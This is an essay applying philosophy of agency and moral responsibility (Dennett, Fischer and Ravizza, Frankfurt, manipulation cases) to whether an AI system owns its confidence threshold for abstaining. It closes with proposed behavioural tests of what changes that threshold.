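Suppose engineers train a program until it abstains when its confidence is below about 0.8. One engineer then takes an untrained network of the same design and types in all of the trained program's parameters by hand. The two programs are now internally identical, so they give the same answers with the same confidence and abstain on the same questions. But the copy has never made an error or received a reward.

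If ownership depends on the system's own learning, the first program's threshold is its own and the copy's is not. Historical theories of function have similar results. The philosopher Ruth Millikan defines an item's function by its history, not by its present properties or dispositions. Likewise, in Dennett's coin detector example, only history distinguishes a detector that started out in the United States from one that the Panamanian government had ordered specially.

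Ludwig supports the opposite intuition with the case of a person who has existed for exactly five minutes. He thinks we would still comfortably explain this person's actions by citing their reasons, and that people who believed they were five minutes old would explain their own actions the same way. If such a person left an exam question blank because they doubted their answer, it would be odd to insist that somebody else had made the decision, or that nobody had.

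Defenders of history can reply that our confidence about the five-minute-old person might be misplaced. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses Swampman, an imaginary exact physical duplicate of a human being that comes into existence by chance. We treat whatever looks, walks and quacks like a duck as a duck, but this is sensible only because anything else is so unlikely to do all three. The rule is unreliable when something that unlikely has happened, and the same might be true of our confidence here.

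This reply is much harder to accept for software, where exact duplicates are common. Companies run many copies of a language model at once, and the copy that answers a user's question is usually not the one that was trained. If copying destroys ownership, hardly any model in use has a threshold of its own, and learning the threshold makes almost no practical difference to whether it does.

The origin theorist could say instead that a copy inherits the original's history. On this view, low confidence leads the copy to abstain because the original learned from its errors to abstain when its confidence was low. The engineer who typed in the copy's parameters need not have understood any of them. Dretske (2000) recalls in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* that his son assembled a television from a kit by following the manual, while understanding almost nothing about electricity.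 The engineer is in much the same position, so the engineer's knowledge does not explain the copy's design in the way it explains the typed 0.8.

Dretske cannot easily appeal to inheritance, however. He told Dennett that reasons explain patterns of behaviour that the organism acquired during its own lifetime. If a copy of a program can inherit what the original learned, it is hard to deny that a cuckoo can inherit what selection gave its ancestors. Accepting inherited histories therefore means giving up the special status of individual learning, which made the trained threshold seem better than the designed one.

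Appealing to inheritance does not remove the problem either. A third engineer who understood neural networks completely might work out every parameter from theory and produce a file identical to the other two. This program would inherit nothing from the training, and its structure would depend on an engineer's knowledge. The origin theorist must therefore say that it does not own its threshold, though the first program does. If someone then mixed up the files, no test of the programs could tell them apart, and we would need the engineers' records to settle who was in control.

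Whether a program controls its own answers seems to depend on how it works now, so it is hard to accept that a difference in history alone could decide the question. If errors became twice as harmful tomorrow, all three programs would go on answering at 0.81, including the one that learned its threshold from its own mistakes. History does matter for other questions. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, because being genuine depends on who printed it, and an investigator would need a threshold's history to find out who was responsible if it let through too many errors.

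## Whether ownership requires the power to revise a threshold for reasons

If the trained program and its typed copy have an equal claim to their threshold, the claim must rest on what they can do now. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, a 1990s essay about the computer in the film *2001*, Dennett (2020) imagines a machine whose programmers wrote its whole past, including false memories of having had a body. He argues that it should have the same moral standing as someone who had really lived that life, because it would have the same abilities and dispositions. Applying this approach to thresholds requires saying which present ability matters, and the main candidate is the ability to revise the threshold for reasons.

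### Control without flexibility

In *Extended Control Systems*, Gentry quotes Dennett's definition of control, which says that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. The "wanting" need not be a human desire, because having a goal is enough. Gentry's example is a camera whose autofocus moves the lens until the subject is sharp. The photographer controls the autofocus, which controls the lens. Gentry adds that such a device must process information about the thing it controls to maintain control by itself.

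By this definition, the program with the 0.8 threshold in its code controls whether its answers reach the user, and the engineer controls the program. Both can have control, just as a photographer and a camera's autofocus can. But the program doesn't control the threshold, because it cannot change it.

Dennett's discussion of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, fits this distinction. He credits the computer with beating Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match, because none of its designers found the winning moves. He compares the designers to Kasparov's teachers, whom nobody credits with Kasparov's wins. Deep Blue's self-monitoring was limited, however. It avoided examining the same line of play twice, but Dennett calls this "an innate policy", "not something under flexible control". Deep Blue could not notice or criticise the parameters that governed its search.

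Similarly, an abstention at 0.6 confidence can be the program's own doing even though the 0.8 threshold is a built-in policy. The same is true if the threshold was trained and the program cannot examine or change it. Dennett objects to Deep Blue's built-in policy because Deep Blue could do nothing about it. He does not object to a designer having written it, since he thinks people could in principle write any program by hand.

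In *There Is No Agency Without Attention*, Bello and Bridewell (2017) divide agents into three grades of control. In the lowest grade, which includes thermostats and cruise control, fixed links lead from inputs to actions. This grade also includes learned policies if the learning served a hard-wired principle such as maximising reward, so a threshold learned from payoffs ranks no higher than one a designer typed in. A deer choosing between drinking and fleeing has more control because it can consider what might happen.

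People have the highest grade of control because they can treat their principles as norms, which they can compare, reinterpret or break. Bello and Bridewell describe a hungry man without his wallet who sees a sandwich on a shop counter. He reasons that taking it would be stealing unless he negotiated to pay later. A program with this kind of control would treat "answer only above 0.8 confidence" as a norm. It could then assess whether the rule made sense when a user needed to know which exit to take from a burning building, since silence might be as dangerous as a wrong answer.

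### Who decides during learning

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, draw a related distinction for agents that use language models and keep learning with little supervision. They call an agent's metacognition extrinsic when fixed loops designed by people direct its learning, and intrinsic when the agent directs its own learning. In STaR, one method they discuss, a model attempts problems and trains on the reasoning that led to right answers, but it never assesses its own abilities or changes how it learns. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game *Minecraft*, tracks its skills and uses them to choose its next task. It still acquires every skill by the same procedure, so Liu and van der Schaar regard its metacognition as only partly intrinsic.

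The self-revising program would count as mostly extrinsic, even though its threshold moves after every answer, because it cannot reconsider the target, step size or rule its designers gave it.

In a footnote, Liu and van der Schaar ask whether reflection can be intrinsic if a person programmed the agent to reflect. They answer that people start every agent, so what matters is whether the agent or an external mechanism exercises control during learning. This answer avoids the problems of origin but again raises the question of where the system ends. Liu and van der Schaar say that an agent's policy depends on its source code as well as its language model. The self-revising program's rule is in its source code, so the rule seems to be part of the agent. If the rule is still external, that must be because it is fixed, and an intrinsic rule would have to be one the agent could change.

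Their case for intrinsic control is practical. A fixed loop may stop working when the tasks change or the agent's abilities outgrow it. They describe the evidence from their case studies as preliminary and call for systematic comparisons. Even if those comparisons favour intrinsic control, they will show that an adaptable threshold is more useful, not whose threshold it is.

### Responding to reasons

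Philosophers have mostly studied responsiveness to reasons in order to explain moral responsibility. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish regulative control, which requires that the agent could really have done otherwise, from guidance control, which does not. Fischer (2006) says in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* that an agent has guidance control of an action if it comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is the process in the agent that actually produced the action.

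The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* explains "moderately" with the example of Matilda, who is enjoying a dance. She need not respond to every good reason to stop. But if she would stop for $1,000 and for no other sum, even a larger one, her responses would be too incoherent to count. Fischer and Ravizza also distinguish recognising reasons (receptivity) from acting on them (reactivity). If Matilda heard that her mother was badly hurt and admitted that she ought to help, but went on dancing, she would be receptive to the reason without reacting to it.

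They require a coherent pattern of receptivity but very little reactivity. They think that if the mechanism would react to even one sufficient reason to do otherwise, it could react to any reason it recognises.

A threshold meets this condition only if the process that sets it can recognise a sensible range of reasons for more or less caution, and the threshold changes in response to at least one of them. A threshold typed in as a constant does not meet it. A program that stores the error penalty, k, and calculates k/(1 + k) responds coherently to new values of k, but a message that a hospital had started using its answers would not change its threshold.

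A language model can at least process such a message. The small models that declined some questions at a stated threshold of 0.5 but answered them at 0.9 were as incoherent as a Matilda who would stop only for $1,000. The frontier models that kept answering under heavy penalties, against their own stated confidence, are closer to the Matilda who admits that she should help her mother. These frontier models might still pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, because it requires little reactivity and other prompts change how often such models abstain.

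Michael McKenna objects to this part of Fischer and Ravizza's account, arguing that an addict who would refuse a drug only for an extremely strong reason may be unable to respond to weaker ones. Fischer and Ravizza reply that a very strong reason can give the addict extra energy or focus, and that a different mechanism then operates. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they have no principled way of telling one mechanism from another. The same difficulty arises with language models. When one added sentence makes a model abstain far more often, the usual mechanism may have responded to a reason, or the sentence may have activated a different mechanism.

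Guidance control also helps clarify what "the power to revise" means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Zappa plays the banjo for his own reasons. A demon, Jerry Garcia, is ready to make him play if he shows any sign of stopping, but never has to intervene. Zappa could not have stopped, yet the process that led him to play would have responded to a good reason if Garcia had been absent.

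Suppose a program reviews its threshold and keeps it at 0.8 because it finds good reasons to. An engineer has installed a monitor that would restore the 0.8 if the program changed it, but the monitor never acts. The program could not have ended up with a different threshold, but its review still explains why it has this one. On Fischer's account, the idle monitor does not take away guidance control. A system can therefore be subject to human oversight and still own its threshold, if its own process for setting the threshold responds to reasons.

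Fischer also requires that the mechanism be the agent's own, which depends on history. During moral education, children come to believe that their choices affect the world and that they are fair targets for reactions such as resentment. By acquiring these beliefs in the right way, and not through trickery or brainwashing, they take responsibility for the mechanism and make it theirs. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require both a present capacity and a past process, so a newly made duplicate of a responsible adult would meet only the first requirement.

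A language model can produce a sentence accepting responsibility for its errors, but it may do so only because developers trained it to, and it is unclear whether it has the corresponding belief. A less demanding version of the requirement might ask the system to keep an accurate record of what its threshold has led to, and to treat a correction as a reason to reconsider both the answer and the threshold. A program could do that without any view about resentment.

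Fischer would probably not call this taking responsibility. But his requirement that agents see themselves as responsible is controversial even for people, because it seems to excuse those who never do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, failing to see oneself as the source of a harm is often part of what makes a person guilty.

### Endorsing a threshold

Harry Frankfurt's theory relies on agreement between two levels of desire. People have desires to do things, and they also have desires about which of those desires should move them to act. Frankfurt compares two addicts who both take a drug because they cannot resist it. The unwilling addict wants not to act on the desire for the drug, while the willing addict wants to act on it. On Frankfurt's view, only the willing addict takes the drug freely, because only that addict's two levels of desire agree.

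Under this theory, a system owns its threshold only if it wants to be guided by it. The system does not need the power to revise the threshold. The willing addict cannot give up the drug, and a system that could never change its threshold of 0.8 might still own it by endorsing it. A system that constantly adjusted its threshold but had no preference about how cautious to be would not own any of the values it used.

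The endorsement does not need a reason either, as Fischer explains in a chapter of O'Connor and Sandis's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010). He thinks this minimal endorsement suits an account of moral responsibility better than one of autonomy, which also requires people to be guided from within. Frankfurt's original theory may therefore not be enough for someone who wants ownership of control to mean autonomy.

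The example programs have no desires, as far as anyone can tell, but a program could reproduce some of the structure of endorsement. Suppose it stores its last 1,000 checked questions, including those it declined. Each week it calculates what it would have scored at every possible threshold, keeps 0.8 if no other value would have done better, and otherwise marks it for replacement. If an engineer locks the threshold at 0.8 after the program has marked it, the program is in roughly the position of the unwilling addict, because the threshold it has to use fails its own standard.

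Michael Bratman's theory may be easier to adapt to machines, because it depends on plans and policies instead of desires about desires. For Bratman, a policy can represent where a person stands because it connects the person's activities over time. A system could adopt a policy of extra caution on medical questions, keep to it for months and use it to settle later conflicts. A language model that keeps no record between conversations could hold such a policy only in its fixed parameters, or in instructions that someone supplied each time.

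### Agents made to order

A skilled enough maker could build an agent that responds to reasons and endorses its own threshold. Philosophers use similar cases against compatibilism, the view that people can act freely and be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Buckareff (2025) describes the best-known series, by Derk Pereboom, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. In all four cases, Professor Plum decides to murder Ms White for selfish reasons and meets both Frankfurt's condition and Fischer and Ravizza's. The table adds a similar case for a threshold.

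| Case | What leads Plum to his decision | Similar case for a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish just before he deliberates | Researchers alter a model's activations while it decides whether to answer |
| 2 | Neuroscientists created him with a program for often selfish reasoning | Designers write a planned level of caution into the model |
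| 3 | His home and community trained him rigorously to reason that way | Developers train the model towards a planned level of caution |
| 4 | Ordinary causes determine his character and his choice | Training produces a level of caution that nobody planned |

Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in case 1, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in case 4 either, although nobody manipulated him there.

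In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, nobody even programs the agent. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Because she knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the world, she can create a zygote that will grow into Ernie, a rational and self-controlled adult who will bring the event about after careful thought. A similar maker might build a model knowing that, in three years, it would learn that errors had become twice as harmful, deliberate, raise its threshold from 0.80 to 0.89 and endorse the change.

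De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* divides the replies into two groups. Soft-line replies accept that the manipulated agent is not responsible but look for a relevant difference between that agent and ordinary people. Hard-line replies hold that the manipulated agent is responsible.

Buckareff gives a soft-line reply to case 1 only. In that case, the process that should be Plum's own decision runs through other people's intentions, so Plum is not exercising agency at all. By this reasoning, extra caution is not a model's own if researchers impose it by changing the model's activations in the middle of a decision, but a trained threshold might be the model's own. Buckareff adds that a device can intervene on its designer's behalf. If the language model is the agent in question, this may count against the wrapper with 0.8 in its code, because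 the wrapper intervenes between the model and the user to carry out the engineer's intention.

Mele has a different soft-line reply for agents whose values change partway through life. Sweet Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists replace her values overnight with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing. The next day she murders a neighbour. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his murders but Sally is not responsible for hers. According to Mele, the difference is that Sally's new values bypassed her ability to evaluate them critically. De Marco and Cyr describe a variation in which an electromagnetic storm makes the same change to a woman called Natalie. If Natalie is not responsible either, Sally's lack of responsibility does not depend on the psychologists' intentions.

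This suggests that the stage of training matters. Early on, a model has no ability to evaluate its level of caution, so training cannot bypass that ability, and the model resembles Ernie. A capable model that developers later retrain to be reckless is more like Sally. If it had instead accepted their arguments for taking more risks, the change would have gone through its ability to evaluate reasons. Mele's condition applies to values that the agent cannot shed, so it also matters whether the retrained model could reconsider its recklessness. An accidental change would raise the same problem, as in Natalie's case.

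Frankfurt accepts that if a manipulator gave someone a new character, that person would be responsible for acting on it, because nobody controls all the circumstances that shape them.

Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, also takes the hard line about Ernie, but he starts with an ordinary conception. John and Mary use contraception, conceive Ernie by accident and raise him. Fischer thinks Ernie can be responsible for what he does at thirty, and that this would not change if his parents had wanted a child, or even if they had intended him to perform that act. He argues that putting Diana in their place changes nothing about Ernie. Fischer concedes that someone who starts with Diana can reason the opposite way, and he calls the result a stalemate.

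In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), Fischer again contends that compatibilists can answer the argument, and he offers an explanation of why it seems convincing. He also defends a positive historical condition on responsibility, which requires the right kind of past and not just the absence of a bad one.

If Fischer's reply is right, a trained threshold can be a model's own even if its developers planned it exactly, and being unplanned would not make it any more the model's own. But the reply helps only agents that otherwise qualify for ownership. Ernie qualifies because he deliberates well and controls himself. A model whose threshold cannot change after training does not, because it cannot revise the threshold for reasons, whatever its developers intended.

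Diana also leaves Ernie alone once she has made him. Developers can retrain a model, rewrite its instructions or reset its threshold at any time. As long as they don't use this power, they are like Garcia standing by as Zappa plays. If they stepped in whenever the model was about to revise its threshold, it would be closer to Plum in case 1.

### A value that nobody chose

A system that revises its threshold needs a standard for doing so, which it may not have chosen. Suppose the self-revising program's confidence is accurate and spread evenly between 0.4 and 1. Answers above a threshold τ then have an average confidence of (1 + τ)/2, so (1 − τ)/2 of them are wrong. At a threshold of 0.8 this is 10%, the program's target.

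If errors become twice as harmful, k rises from 4 to 8. The best threshold is then 0.89 and the matching error rate is about 5.6%, but the program will keep aiming for 10%. Its designers could fix this with a second rule:

target = 1/(2(1 + k)).

The program can now revise its target, but something has to supply k. A third rule could estimate k by asking users how many right answers they would give up to avoid one wrong one. That rule needs a decision about which users to ask and how to weight their answers. Every new rule makes one value revisable but adds another fixed one. A rule that could rewrite itself would have the same problem, because its original version would determine which changes it accepted.

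Gary Watson raised a similar objection to Frankfurt's theory. If acting on a desire is not enough to make an action free, it is unclear why adding a desire about that desire should help, since the person may not have chosen the second desire either. In his chapter, Fischer compares adding another desire to explaining that the Earth rests on a giant tortoise, which rests on another tortoise.

People face the same regress. A student may raise her threshold because a wrong answer costs her 10 shekels, but she did not choose to care about money. If she asks whether she cares about it too much, she has to judge by her other values. Some of those may have come from earlier reflection, but that reflection also started from values she already had.

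Mickelson suggests that the real problem in Ernie's case is that he did not create himself in the way freedom would require, and that deterministic laws are not why he failed to do so. Mickelson concludes that if this explanation is right, free will is impossible. Someone could accept that conclusion and deny that anyone owns a threshold, but the demand for self-creation would then give no reason to treat programs differently from people.

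One reply is that a threshold is a program's own if the program can change it for reasons, even if it cannot change the standard by which it judges those reasons. An example in Ismael's *Self-Organization and Self-Governance* (2010) supports this reply. Each member of a ship's crew follows a simple script, and none of them has a plan for the whole ship. Their readings go to a map, where the ship's position is compared with its destination, and the resulting orders change the next readings. For Ismael, a ship that works this way governs itself, although its crew's scripts are fixed. A termite colony, by contrast, builds elaborate structures without any central model of what it is doing.

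A program's equivalent of the map would be a place where information about its threshold, errors and aims came together and affected the threshold. A trained model might have no such place. Its caution could result from many separate features of the network, none of which represents how cautious the model is, and in that respect it would be more like the colony.

However, this reply may be too permissive. The self-revising program combines an error count with a target and uses them to move its threshold. One could exclude the program by saying that an error count is too narrow to be a reason, but that requires deciding how wide a range of reasons is enough.

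In his later work, Frankfurt says that review can also stop when people endorse a desire without inner conflict and judge that further thought would not change their minds. They then identify with the desire. A program that never reviews its threshold has no conflict about it either, so the absence of conflict can show ownership only if the program has reviewed the threshold. Frankfurt faced the same problem with an addict who stops resisting out of weariness, so he added that the endorsement must be active.

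Alternatively, ownership could be a matter of degree. Josh Shepherd's theory of control, which Gentry adapts to artifacts, measures control partly by how closely an agent's behaviour matches its goal across a large and well-chosen range of circumstances. Ownership of a threshold could similarly depend on how many kinds of relevant change the threshold would adjust to, and how accurately. This would be a better measure than counting the levels that a system can revise, because a program with five badly designed rules is not more in control than one with a single good rule.

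By that measure, the typed constant scores zero and the program with the stored penalty scores a little. Careful adults score much higher, but not perfectly, since they still trust their confidence when deceptive questions make it unreliable. The measure has no built-in cut-off, so anyone who needs a yes or no will have to pick one. It is still more informative than requiring only one revisable level, because it distinguishes the self-revising program from a system that could also take account of new stakes or a warning about its confidence.

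### Testing what moves a threshold

Researchers can measure this range by changing the circumstances and estimating the threshold from behaviour before and after. They need a separate measure of confidence each time, because confidence may change too.

Researchers could start with a version of the experiment that Goldsmith and Koriat proposed for animals, changing the stakes without retraining the system. The threshold should rise when the penalty for errors rises and fall when it falls. Testing both directions matters because mentioning a penalty might by itself make a language model more cautious. A model that became stricter when the penalty fell would be reacting to the mention of a penalty rather than to its size.

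They could also make the confidence signal worse. Suppose that 70% of a program's answers are right, and that researchers replace a random half of its confidence scores with scores from other answers. An answer with a score of c is now right with probability

0.5c + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5c + 0.35.

With k = 4, the program should answer only when an answer's chance of being right exceeds 0.8, so it should raise its threshold on the score from 0.8 to 0.9. The self-revising program would instead keep raising its threshold until it stopped answering, because even answers with a score of 1 are now right only 85% of the time and no threshold can bring errors down to 10%. With scores spread evenly from 0.4 to 1, it could have earned an average of 0.125 per answer by answering only when the score was above 0.9. The rule moves the threshold in the right direction but doesn't factor in what the program loses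 by not answering.

To test whether a system can revise its threshold for reasons, researchers would have to give it some evidence that its scores had become unreliable, such as a warning or the results of its recent answers. Even then, a failure to revise the threshold would be weak evidence against ownership, because people often fail similar tests.

A third test would give a reason in words, without a number. Researchers might tell the system that a nurse will use its answers to set drug doses. The next table compares the thresholds of three programs, all starting at 0.8, with those of an ideal system.

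| System | Penalty doubles | Half the scores are replaced | A nurse will use the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed constant | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Stored penalty | 0.89, if it receives the new k | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Self-revising | About 0.80 | Rises until it stops answering | About 0.80 |
| Ideal | 0.89 | 0.90 | Higher than 0.80 |

The threshold should also fall if the system learns that a pharmacist will check every dose, and stay the same if it learns only that the nurse works on Tuesdays. These comparisons help distinguish weighing a reason from obeying an instruction. A model that stops abstaining because a prompt forbids it has followed an order, and it might have done so even if the order made no sense.

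Dennett uses a similar standard to distinguish education from brainwashing. He says people can think for themselves if they are still open to new evidence and rational persuasion. Bello and Bridewell add that an agent with the highest grade of control can choose not to do as it is told. Researchers could therefore test the system by pressing it to answer without giving it a reason. If its threshold changed to suit whoever spoke last, the speakers would control the threshold more than the system did.

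Finally, researchers could test whether the change carries over to new tasks. They would need to look for transfer of the change rather than of the threshold, since the typed 0.8 already applies to every topic. A system that becomes stricter about a nurse's questions on drug doses should also become stricter about her questions on allergies, before it receives any feedback on that subject, but not about film trivia. If it becomes able to ask a pharmacist for help, it should do so for the doses it is unsure about.

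Transfer also makes it less likely that the system has just learned to abstain when it sees the word "nurse". To reduce that risk further, researchers could use reasons that are unlikely to appear in its training data, such as an invented machine that jams after every wrong answer. They could then ask unrelated questions before returning to the machine. The system should still be strict about it, unless it has since learned that the fault was repaired.
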